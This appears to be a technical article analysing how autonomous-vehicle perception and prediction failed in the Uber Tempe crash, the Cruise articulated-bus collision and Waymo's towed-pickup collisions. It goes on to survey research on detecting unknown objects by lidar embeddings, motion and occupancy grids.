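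The system therefore predicted that she would stay still after almost every change of class. If the new class lasted long enough, the system applied that class's goal and predicted that she would move along the left lane, until the class changed again. The class changed several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

The system also gave no goal to objects it classed as "other". It assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the vehicle's path. It classed Herzberg as "other" for one second after the lidar first detected her, and in that time she walked about a metre and a half closer to the SUV's lane.

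The stationary forecast also produced a poor plan for avoiding her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in the SUV's lane, the planner chose to pass her on the right. She was walking toward that space, and three-tenths of a second later the plan no longer worked.

Linking detections only when their classes match can lead a tracker to discard a track, but it also helps keep nearby objects separate. When a cyclist passes close to a pedestrian, a tracker that ignores class may attach the cyclist's latest position to the pedestrian's track, so that the pedestrian appears to have jumped sideways. *CAMO-MOT* (2022), a paper on tracking with cameras and lidar, adds a large penalty for matching objects of different classes because confusion between classes often breaks tracks in crowded scenes.

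A tracker that requires matching classes can lose an object when the detector gets its class wrong. *QDTrack* (2022) describes such a tracker and reports a failure much like the one in Tempe. Another object hides a rider's bicycle, the detector changes the class from "rider" to "pedestrian", and the tracker fails to link the two detections. In an example from *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024), two trackers receive the same detections of a red bus. One loses the bus when the detector misclassifies it, while the other follows it throughout and corrects its class. The example was chosen to illustrate the paper's method, but it does show that a tracker can keep following an object despite a wrong class.

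### No goal of crossing the road

Classifying Herzberg correctly would have solved only part of the problem. Uber's system gave pedestrians a goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. For a pedestrian crossing elsewhere, the system could forecast the crossing only from the velocity measured in their track, and it could use that track only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

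Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. The median contained a brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The company's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers during testing. Uber trained operators to handle jaywalkers on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians, but its forecasting software did not account for jaywalking.

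The NTSB accepted that a system still under development would misclassify some objects, but concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk. It said Uber should have added other layers of protection for when that happened.

### One second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had forecast a collision. It then delayed braking for one second, a step Uber called "action suppression."

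Uber had introduced this delay to limit false alarms, since a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these 25 followed unnecessary braking.

The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. During the delay, the system checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

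If the danger remained after one second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only when this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It wasn't designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg.

Removing the delay would have done little on its own. If the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and built up towards 7 m/s² as quickly as its limits allowed, the brakes would have taken more than a second to reach full force. By calculation from the recorded speeds, the SUV would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been roughly 25 mph, which would have given her a better chance of surviving.

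The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had arranged for these to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her in 17 cases, mostly because slowing the SUV gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its system. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either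 avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### The operator and the company

The SUV didn't respond to Herzberg in time because of its software, but the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with one second left.

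The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. In the forward camera video, she seems to appear from darkness only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found it much easier to see than the video suggests.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for creating conditions in which an operator could stop paying attention without anyone noticing. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber originally put two people in each vehicle but removed the second a few months before the crash. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed these problems as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak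 oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

These findings are consistent with the account of the software, because Uber knew its system would make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them. The crash required both to fail. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for the crash, reports that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court.

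### Whether keeping the track would have been enough

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so detection didn't fail. An obvious remedy is to keep an object's track when its class changes. Extending her motion in a straight line from that track would probably have been enough to predict that she would cross the car's path.

By 4.2 seconds before impact, lidar had been measuring her position for a second. If the system had estimated her walking speed to within 20%, its forecast of her position at impact would have been wrong by at most about 1.4 metres. The SUV's lane was 4.1 metres wide, so if she was near the middle of it at impact, the forecast would still have put her in the lane.

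The SUV could then have stopped with steady braking of about 2.5 m/s². At 2.6 seconds it would have needed about 4 m/s², and at 1.2 seconds more than 8 m/s², which exceeded the system's limit. Allowing for the limit on how quickly it could increase braking, the system's last chance to plan a complete stop came a little over two seconds before impact. (All of these are calculations from the recorded speeds.)

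But Uber's forecaster used both an object's motion and the goal assigned to its class, and the recordings suggest that the goal could outweigh the motion. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the system classified Herzberg as a bicycle without interruption. Its rules allowed it to use her track for that whole second, in which she moved about 1.6 metres sideways, but it still forecast that she would continue along the left lane.

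A longer track might have changed that forecast. Had the system kept everything since the first lidar detection, it would have had more than four metres of sideways movement by the 2.5-second mark, which is hard to reconcile with a bicycle riding along a lane. However, the system would still have given "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary unless Uber changed that rule too. Keeping the track was therefore necessary for a good forecast while the class was changing, but probably not sufficient unless measured motion also had more influence on the result.

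Giving motion more influence can make a system brake unnecessarily. Pedestrians who walk quickly towards the kerb usually stop there, but a system that extended everyone's motion in a straight line would brake for many of them. The goals exist partly to prevent this. There was much more reason to trust Herzberg's motion, because she was already in the road and had crossed most of the way to the SUV's lane.

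Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the Tempe crash to show how hard it is to trace a collision to one component. They argue that even with the internal records, it isn't clear whether the forecaster itself was faulty or failed because it was given the wrong classes. They propose rerunning a crash in simulation with one component replaced by an ideal version, to see whether the collision still happens. For Tempe, that would mean one run with perfect classes and another with perfect forecasts. A third run could change only the rule on discarding tracks, to test whether that would have prevented the collision.

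The simulation Uber reported to the NTSB did not distinguish between these possibilities. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its software of September 2018, which included all its technical changes up to then. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, forecast that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. This is encouraging, but the new software classified her correctly early on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would have handled a class that kept changing. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely.

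### What Uber changed

Uber told the NTSB that its system now kept all of an object's previous positions when the class changed, and used both the positions and the class to forecast the object's path. The system could also assign pedestrians away from crosswalks the goal of crossing the road. Uber shortened the one-second delay, checked the effects, and then removed it. It allowed the system to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and let braking build up four times as quickly. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency and then left Volvo's own collision-avoidance system on.

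When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each vehicle and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Keeping an object's tracking history helps only if the system continues to track the object. In a later crash, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after another car had struck her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the robotaxi stopped tracking her two seconds before impact and then detected her only intermittently.

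Uber said that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At the same braking rate, a car needs less than a third as much distance to stop from 25 mph as from 45 mph, so the system could wait longer for better measurements before it had to brake hard. Uber's result therefore doesn't show how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily at the speed the SUV was travelling in Tempe.

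## An articulated bus and a towed pickup: familiar vehicles that moved in unfamiliar ways

In Tempe, Uber's system never consistently classified the person in front of it. Two 2023 collisions involved a city bus and a pickup truck, vehicles that robotaxis encounter all the time. The companies attributed the collisions to wrong predictions, and neither reported any trouble detecting or classifying the vehicle. In both cases, the software wrongly predicted how two connected bodies would move together.

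### The front of the bus disappears

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The collision happened on Haight Street, according to Claims Journal (2023). According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car hit the bus at about 10 mph, and the crash slightly damaged the car's front fender and injured nobody.

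The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), its formal notice of the defect to NHTSA, the system detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the robotaxi. As the bus moved into the robotaxi's lane, its rear section blocked the view of its front section. When the bus then slowed, the system inferred that the front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would keep moving with it, so the robotaxi began braking too late.

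Cruise explains that its system had recognised that the bus could bend, and therefore predicted that the rear section would follow the front section's path. This is a sensible way to predict a turn, because when an articulated bus pulls away from the kerb, the rear section passes through roughly the same place as the front section a second or two later. A system that treated the rear section as a separate vehicle might predict that it would continue along the kerb when it was about to swing into the lane.

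But once the front section is out of sight, this method's forecast for the visible part of the bus depends on a guess about the hidden part. Suppose the robotaxi and the bus are both going 8 metres per second (18 mph), 10 metres apart, when the bus begins to brake at 2 m/s² (invented figures). If the robotaxi responds immediately, it can brake at 1.3 m/s² and stop 2 metres behind the bus. If it waits two seconds because it forecasts that the bus will keep its speed, it has to brake at 4 m/s² to stop at the same distance. If it waits three seconds, the gap is only 1 metre, and even if it brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the bus at a closing speed of about 11 mph.

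The rear section's movement would reveal the error well before then. In this example, it is 1 metre behind its forecast position after one second and 4 metres behind after two. Because the joint holds the two sections together, these measurements also show that the front section is slowing, contrary to its forecast. If the front had kept going at 8 metres per second, the bus would have stretched by 4 metres. By Cruise's account, its system used the connection only to forecast the rear section, which it could detect, from the front section, which it couldn't.

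Cruise's recall report says the error could occur only if the system first detected both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front, and the bus slowed down close to the robotaxi within the next few seconds. The robotaxi might have done better if it had come up behind the bus and only ever detected the rear section, because it would have had no hidden front section to base the forecast on. The time limit suggests that the system stopped relying on the front section a few seconds after losing sight of it, although Cruise doesn't say so.

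### What Cruise changed

Cruise updated the software on its whole fleet on 25 March, two days after the collision, and on 3 April submitted a recall report covering 300 vehicles. A software recall is mostly paperwork for a company that owns all its cars, since no customer has to bring one in for repair. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2023), the regulator's letter acknowledging the recall, describes the error as affecting articulated vehicles "such as buses and tractor trailers", so it wasn't limited to one model of bus.

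Cruise said the update would significantly improve how its cars drove near articulated vehicles, and that the error did not recur in its tests. It did not say what the update changed. Its engineers might have given more weight to the rear section's measured speed, or made the system drop the hidden section from its forecast sooner. They might also have removed the feature that caused the problem, a feature Cruise had introduced in a software release on 12 January.

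That January date weakens one of Cruise's arguments that the error was rare. The company pointed out that its cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind, but only the miles from the ten weeks after the January release were driven with the faulty software. Cruise also said its extensive simulations showed that similar collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. The simulations are more relevant, but the company's public account gives no figures for them.

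### A pickup towed backwards and at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in a shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out to the right, partly into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi in that lane approached from behind, and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup in much the same way. Neither robotaxi had riders, and nobody was hurt.

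Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7013*, a copy of Waymo's report to NHTSA on the first collision, puts it at 10:25 Pacific time, with the robotaxi travelling south at 35 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6878*, a copy of Waymo's report on the second, puts it at 10:27, with the other robotaxi travelling east at 23 mph. The tow truck had therefore apparently turned a corner between the collisions, and the pickup was still sticking out afterwards. The two-minute interval may not be exact, since NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that these records can be incomplete or unverified.

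Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says that a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck led the company's system to forecast the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) more specifically describes a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle has "a significant steer angle applied", which keeps the vehicle at an angle to the tow truck. Because this pickup was facing backwards, its rearmost axle would have been its front axle, whose wheels steer.

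### Why the pickup did not go where it pointed

The angle matters because vehicles nearly always travel along their own length. Suppose the tow truck is driving straight ahead, with the pickup behind it at an angle of 20 degrees. If the pickup's far bumper is 5 metres from the point where the pickup is attached, the middle of that bumper is 5 × sin 20°, or 1.7 metres, to the right of the tow truck's centreline. If the pickup is 2 metres wide and the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the corner of the bumper would be about 90 centimetres inside the robotaxi's lane.

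Every part of the pickup is moving straight down the road, with no sideways speed at all. A forecaster that expects the pickup to move along its own length would instead give it two components of velocity:

- forward: 15 × cos 20° = 14.1 metres per second
- to the left: 15 × sin 20° = 5.1 metres per second

In the forecast, the pickup leaves the robotaxi's lane in less than a fifth of a second and is 5 metres to the left after one second. The planner would treat the lane as about to clear and have no reason to slow down, but the real pickup would stay where it was.

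This calculation holds even though the pickup was facing backwards. Its nose pointed towards the robotaxi, so a forecaster that relied on heading alone would predict that it would drive the wrong way up the street. Radar and tracking would show that it was moving away, so the forecaster could treat it as a vehicle in reverse. But a pickup reversing with its wheels straight also moves along its own length, so the forecaster would still predict that it would move left.

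A forecaster that recognised the pickup as something being towed could make a similar mistake. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning in Dense Highway Traffic* (2023) gives equations for a vehicle pulling a trailer. When the towing vehicle drives straight, the equation for the trailer's angle becomes:

dθ/dt = −(v / L) × sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the trailer and the towing vehicle, v is the speed, and L is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axle. The minus sign means the angle always shrinks. If L is 3.5 metres, an angle of 20 degrees falls to about 1 degree within 10 metres of driving, which takes two-thirds of a second at 15 metres per second. This forecaster would also predict that the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck, leaving the robotaxi's lane almost immediately.

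The equation assumes that the trailer's wheels point along its body. If they are turned by an angle δ, the condition that they roll without sliding sideways gives a different result:

dθ/dt = −(v / (L × cos δ)) × sin(θ − δ)

The angle now settles at δ instead of zero. With the wheels turned 20 degrees, the pickup stays 20 degrees out of line, because at that angle its wheels point straight down the road. It would return to the same angle after a corner, which would explain why it was still sticking out when the second robotaxi reached it.

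#### Forecasters that enforce the rule

Some research forecasters build in the rule that vehicles go where they point. *Social-WaGDAT* (2020), for instance, uses a standard set of equations called the bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. One of the equations says how fast the car's heading ψ changes:

dψ/dt = (v / l) × sin β

In this equation, β is the angle between the car's direction of travel and its long axis, and l is the distance from its centre of mass to its rear axle. A car moving at an angle to its body must therefore be turning. At 15 metres per second, with β at 20 degrees and l at 1.75 metres, it would be turning at nearly 170 degrees a second. The towed pickup wasn't turning, so the model can't reproduce its motion with any combination of speed and steering.

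Engineers have good reason to use such equations. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) tested a forecaster that predicted a vehicle's positions and headings separately, and found that about 20% of its forecasts were physically impossible for a vehicle. Adding the equations removed those forecasts and made the headings much more accurate. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another approach, in which a separate check replaces impossible forecasts with simpler, rule-based ones. A check designed for ordinary vehicles could reject even a correct forecast of the towed pickup's path, because no pickup can drive that way under its own power.

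*TPK* (2025) explains that designers can choose different equations for different types of road user, such as one model for cars and another for pedestrians. Even a correct classification can then lead to the wrong equations. For example, classifying the towed pickup in Phoenix as a pickup would select the equations for a pickup that someone is driving.

Waymo hasn't said whether its forecaster used rules of this kind. A neural network could learn the same assumption without any equations, since almost every vehicle in its training data would have moved along its own length. It's also unclear from the company's statements whether the system predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it pointed or swing in behind the tow truck, since either mistake would fit Waymo's description.

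### Dates and missing details

| | Cruise and the bus | Waymo and the towed pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 23 March 2023 | 11 December 2023 (two collisions) |
| First vehicles updated | 25 March 2023 | 20 December 2023 |
| Whole fleet updated | 25 March 2023 | 12 January 2024 |
| Recall report filed | 3 April 2023 | 13 February 2024, amended 16 February |
| Vehicles covered | 300 | 444 |

This was Waymo's first recall, according to Cuthbertson's *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall* (2024). Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA five times before filing its report, starting on 15 December. It amended the report because NHTSA, in its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), asked which component was involved and how Waymo had identified the affected vehicles.

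In the amended report, Waymo answers those questions but leaves the description of the cause as "NR" (not reported), as Cruise did in its report. Waymo doesn't give the pickup's angle or the path its system forecast, or say whether either robotaxi braked before the collision. It also doesn't explain why its independent collision-avoidance systems, described in its 2020 safety report, failed to prevent the contact. In the amended report, it says only that a new software release contained the fix, so an outsider can't tell whether Waymo corrected its forecasts for all towed and joined vehicles or only for arrangements much like this one.

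Waymo calls the situation "exceptionally rare" without giving a figure. The Autopian's *Two Self-Driving Waymo Taxis Get Confused By A Pickup Being Towed Backwards* argues in an editor's note that things like this happen on the roads every day and that no human driver would have been confused. They disagree partly because they define the situation differently. Tow trucks often pull vehicles backwards, but Waymo's description covers only vehicles held persistently out of line by their turned wheels. The editor's point about human drivers is harder to dismiss, because a driver who saw the pickup sticking into the lane would probably slow down or move over without knowing why it was at an angle.

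### When observed motion should override the forecast

Both systems seem to have measured the vehicle in front of them reasonably well. Cruise says its robotaxi reacted to the predicted movement of the bus's front section rather than the actual movement of its rear section, and it reports no sensor fault. Waymo's explanation implies that its system had measured the angle between the pickup and the tow truck. Neither company has released its recordings, so a poor measurement could still have contributed.

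In both cases, the robotaxi seems to have given more weight to a usually correct assumption about how two connected bodies move than to what it could measure. Cruise's system treated the hidden front section of the bus as still moving forward. Waymo's seems to have predicted that the pickup would straighten out or move in the direction it pointed.

A system can check such an assumption by comparing its earlier forecasts with what happened next. For the invented pickup, a forecast made one second ago would be wrong by 5 metres, always in the same direction, because the pickup would never move left as predicted. If the robotaxi were gaining on it at 2 metres per second, closing the last 10 metres would take five seconds. A system that updated ten times a second could make about 40 comparisons in that time, after waiting one second for the first result. The word "persistent" in Waymo's explanation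 is important because an ordinary trailer can be at 20 degrees for a moment as it comes out of a turn, but not after another 30 metres of straight road.

Cruise's system had much less time to react to the bus. In the earlier example, the rear section was only 1 metre behind its forecast position after one second, and the robotaxi had to start braking within about two seconds to stop comfortably. But the evidence was easier to interpret, because a vehicle directly ahead was slowing down and the robotaxi was going to reach its rear section first, whatever the front section was doing.

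Always extending an object's recent motion would also cause errors, such as when a pedestrian walks quickly towards the kerb and then stops. In the 2019 tests of *Deep Kinematic Models*, the method that did this had the largest errors of any method compared. It would also have been wrong about the bus a few seconds earlier, when the rear section was still beside the kerb and about to follow the front section into the lane. A better rule would be to prioritise recent motion when forecasting the next second or so, and to do so further ahead when the other assumptions have just produced several wrong forecasts in a row.

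Uber's system in Tempe discarded useful history each time it changed the object's class, but the bus collision shows that keeping history can also cause errors. Cruise's system kept an earlier observation of the bus's front section and relied on it after the situation had changed. A prediction system needs to keep track of hidden objects, but it should give an earlier observation less weight as it ages, and less still when it conflicts with current sensor data.

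### One error in every car

After the first collision in Phoenix, a second was quite likely if another Waymo car came up behind the pickup, because two robotaxis with the same software, approaching in the same lane, will tend to make the same forecast and respond in the same way. Suppose instead that one human driver in a hundred would have hit the pickup. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that two particular drivers would both hit it would be one in 10,000.

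Cars running the same software can behave differently because of small differences in position and timing. All 300 of Cruise's cars had the faulty software, and they encountered articulated buses every day, but only one hit a bus. The error depended on the bus braking within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from the car's view. The towed pickup stayed at the same angle while the tow truck was driving, so each robotaxi that approached it met nearly the same conditions.

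The collisions were only about two minutes apart, which left Waymo no time to write and test a fix. It could have prevented the second only by stopping the cars nearby or warning them about the tow truck. The Autopian suggests that a company whose cars crash twice in the same way within minutes might consider shutting down until a fix is ready. Waymo kept its service running during the nine days before the update began and the 23 days it took to reach every car. Its recall report lists no more collisions of this kind, so a shutdown would apparently not have prevented any, but Waymo couldn't have been sure of that on 11 December.

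Robotaxis can also repeat an error in different cities. In December 2025, Waymo announced another recall because its cars had illegally passed school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA had opened an investigation after a case in Georgia, and authorities in Texas had asked the company to suspend service in school districts. Waymo declined the request, saying it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient.

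The number of cars that can share a software error has grown quickly. Waymo's towed-vehicle recall covered 444 vehicles. A recall over collisions with roadway barriers covered 1,212, according to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025). Another, over freeway construction zones, covered 3,871, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). If those extra cars drive in the same districts, a tow truck pulling a badly angled pickup across town will pass more of them before anyone can intervene.

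## Detecting an object without knowing what it is

The bus in San Francisco and the pickup in Phoenix both belonged to classes that the robotaxis' software knew. If a road user belongs to no known class, the vehicle first has to detect that something is there. Engineers call this class-agnostic detection. The system detects that an object fills a space, or that it is moving, without identifying it.

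Lidar still records points from a pedicab that the system doesn't recognise, but the system has to group those points together and separate them from road, hedge and noise.

### Grouping the points that fit no known class

The 2019 system built by Wong and colleagues uses a neural network to give every lidar point an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The network learns to give similar embeddings to points on the same object and different embeddings to points on different objects. It doesn't need an object's class to do this, so it may also be able to group the points on a horse.

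For the road, and for each vehicle, pedestrian or motorbike it detects, the network calculates a typical embedding and a number σ² that describes how much the object's points vary around it. It then scores how well each lidar point fits:

score = −D² / (2σ²) − (F / 2) × log σ²

D is the distance between the point's embedding and the typical embedding, and F is how many numbers an embedding contains. A large σ² would allow points that hardly resemble an object to be assigned to it, so the second term lowers the score as σ² grows. If σ² is 1, the second term is zero, so a point at distance 1 scores −0.5 and a point at distance 4 scores −8.

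The network also learns a fixed score for a point belonging to no known object. If that score were −3 (an invented figure), the point at distance 1 would join the object and the point at distance 4 would count as unknown.

The system then sorts the unknown points into separate objects by linking those that are close together. Its measure of closeness mixes physical distance with the distance between embeddings:

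d² = β × (physical distance)² + (1 − β) × (embedding distance)²

The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between physical distance and embedding distance. If two pedicabs are waiting 30 centimetres apart, physical distance alone would probably merge them, but different embeddings can keep them separate. In a test that first removed all points on known objects, physical distance alone recovered 63.9% of the unknown objects, and combining the two distances recovered 79.6%.

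On ordinary test drives, the complete system found 71.3% of unknown objects within a 160-by-160-metre square centred on the car. It found 66.5% of the 289 rare objects in a separate collection, which included forklifts, tractors and horses. In one scene it labelled a construction vehicle "unknown" when it should have recognised it, but it still detected the vehicle as a single object, and a planner can handle a wrong label far better than a missing object.

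Wong and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. Their annotators had marked only separate, removable things, not items such as a flag fixed to a building, so an extra detection wasn't necessarily an error.

Unlabelled objects also appeared throughout the training recordings, so the network could learn what "unknown" objects usually look like. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method did poorly in later tests on unexpected objects in camera images, and attributes this to its reliance on unlabelled examples. The 66.5% result is some evidence against that explanation, because it came from a collection that was kept out of training. But similar objects could have appeared, unlabelled, in the 5,000 training scenarios.

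*Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) describes another way to decide that a point is unknown. Rather than relying on class probabilities that must sum to one, this network estimates how much evidence it has for each class. In the standard version of the technique, with K classes:

uncertainty = K / (K + total evidence)

With three classes and total evidence of 27, the uncertainty is 0.1. If the evidence totals only 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.86, and the system can treat the point as part of an unknown object. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on two driving datasets. But the method is trained to assign high uncertainty to unknown regions, so it may also depend on which unknown things those regions contain.

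### Finding objects by their motion

A moving object can be detected by its motion even if nothing like it appeared in training. *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Najibi, Ji and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo researchers used this to label recorded drives without human annotators. They began with scene flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each lidar point moves between one scan and the next.

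Scene flow is hard to calculate because the laser hits slightly different spots on a pedicab in every scan, so no point has an exact match in the next scan. The software first fits a flat surface to the road and discards the points near it. It also discards points that have moved at less than about 20 centimetres per second since earlier scans, which removes much of the stationary background. It splits the remaining points into clusters and searches for each cluster in the next scan, up to 2.5 metres beyond where it was. A small neural network then shifts the cluster's points until they land as close as possible to the points in the next scan, with a penalty if points in the same cluster move differently.

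If the scans are a tenth of a second apart, a pedicab travelling at 4 metres per second moves 40 centimetres between them. The points on the driver's back, the bench and the roof should all move roughly that far.

The software then drops every point moving slower than 1 metre per second and groups the rest twice, once by position and once by flow. It assigns two points to the same object only if they are in the same group both times. A pedestrian walking past the pedicab at 1.5 metres per second therefore becomes a separate object, even when close enough to touch it.

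Next, the software draws the smallest box that fits around each group and lines up with its direction of motion. It links the boxes into tracks, then overlays all the scans in a track to build a fuller shape, because one scan may show the pedicab's rear and a later one its side. It then copies the completed box back to every moment of the recording. A car on the road can't do this because it doesn't have the later scans, so the researchers used the boxes to train a detector that could work without those scans.

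This approach avoids some of the errors in the earlier crashes. A tracker with no classes can't discard a track when the class changes, as Uber's did in Tempe. Elaine Herzberg was also walking fast enough to pass the speed cut-off. For the towed pickup in Phoenix, the box would line up with the direction of travel, straight down the road, instead of with the pickup's body. In the earlier example of a pickup turned by 20 degrees, the box would be about 3.6 metres wide. That overstates the pickup's size, but the box would include the corner sticking into the robotaxi's lane.

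### What happened when Waymo's researchers withheld a class

Najibi and colleagues used the Waymo dataset, which has human labels for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. They combined pedestrians and cyclists into one group and withheld the human labels for either that group or vehicles. One detector learned only from the remaining human labels, and another also learned from boxes that the motion method had made for the objects whose labels were withheld. They tested both detectors within an area of 100 by 40 metres around the car.

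The researchers trained forecasters in the same way. Each forecaster predicted six possible paths for the next eight seconds, and the researchers scored only the one closest to the actual path. The table shows average precision for detection and the forecast errors that Najibi and colleagues report.

| Human labels | Motion labels added | Vehicles (AP) | Pedestrians and cyclists (AP) | Average forecast error | Error after 8 seconds |
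|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | No | 97.5 | 0.0 | 2.12 m | 5.93 m |
| Vehicles | Yes | 97.5 | 20.8 | 1.89 m | 4.79 m |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | No | 0.0 | 88.7 | 9.53 m | 22.31 m |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Yes | 65.4 | 88.7 | 2.15 m | 5.55 m |

A detector trained only on vehicles scored zero at detecting people, and the reverse was also true. The motion labels recovered much of the lost performance for vehicles but far less for pedestrians and cyclists, who are smaller and slower. A pedicab is nearly as wide as a small car but moves like a slow cyclist, so the improvement for pedicabs would probably fall between those for the two groups.

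The forecasts improved most when vehicles were the class withheld from training. A forecaster that had learned only from pedestrians and cyclists underestimated the speed of cars and sometimes predicted that they would drive along a crosswalk. Motion labels cut its error in predicting positions eight seconds ahead from 22.31 metres to 5.55. The errors are averages over all the road users in the test, so they don't show how well the forecaster handled the withheld class alone.

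The researchers also trained a detector with no human labels. It scored 42.1 for moving objects of every kind, compared with 4.7 for one trained on groups formed by position alone, so motion supplied nearly all the useful information. The flow estimates had an average error of only 1.7 centimetres per point, but most of the points were stationary or slow. Among points moving at 3 to 6 metres per second, which would include a pedicab, the estimated and true speed groups overlapped by only 47%.

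The researchers found that the motion labels covered half of the moving objects, and that 31% of the boxes matched no human-labelled object. Some of those boxes were probably right, because the method also detected things the annotators had no class for, such as a stroller.

The trained detector scored higher than the labels it was trained on (40.4 against 35.5 when the test included harder objects). The false boxes in those labels followed no consistent pattern, so the detector learned to ignore them. But it can also learn to ignore real objects that rarely appear. In one scene, the motion method had correctly boxed a cyclist, but the detector had low confidence that anything was there. The researchers attributed this to the small number of cyclists in the training data.

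The experiment withheld the labels for pedestrians and cyclists, but both still appeared throughout the training recordings and gave the motion method plenty of examples. It is therefore good evidence that a company can do without human labels for a common class. It is weaker evidence about road users that the fleet has hardly ever recorded, and a pedicab would be much rarer than a cyclist.

### Marking the space that is occupied

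A vehicle can also skip sorting points into objects. An occupancy grid divides the area around the vehicle into small cells and records whether something occupies each one. Occupancy flow adds a speed and direction to each occupied cell, so the vehicle can estimate which cells will be occupied a moment later.

With cells 50 centimetres wide, a pedicab might fill a block three cells across and five long. If each cell has a forward speed of 4 metres per second, the block should be eight cells further on after a second. The planner can then check whether any cell on its intended path will be full. It doesn't need to identify the block as a pedicab, or even determine whether it is one object or two.

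*MotionNet* (Wu, Chen and Metaxas, 2020) describes a network that takes a series of lidar scans and gives each grid cell a motion and a class. The paper suggests using it as a backup to a detector that draws boxes. This would have suited the towed pickup, because the cells the pickup filled in the robotaxi's lane were all moving straight ahead, whichever way it pointed.

The drawback is that nothing forces the cells of one object to stay together. If the cells at the front of a 2.5-metre pedicab have an estimated speed of 4.5 metres per second and those at the back 3.5, the forecast pedicab is 5.5 metres long after three seconds. Wu and colleagues train their network to make neighbouring cells move consistently, which reduces this stretching, but a small error in speed still causes an error in position that grows with time.

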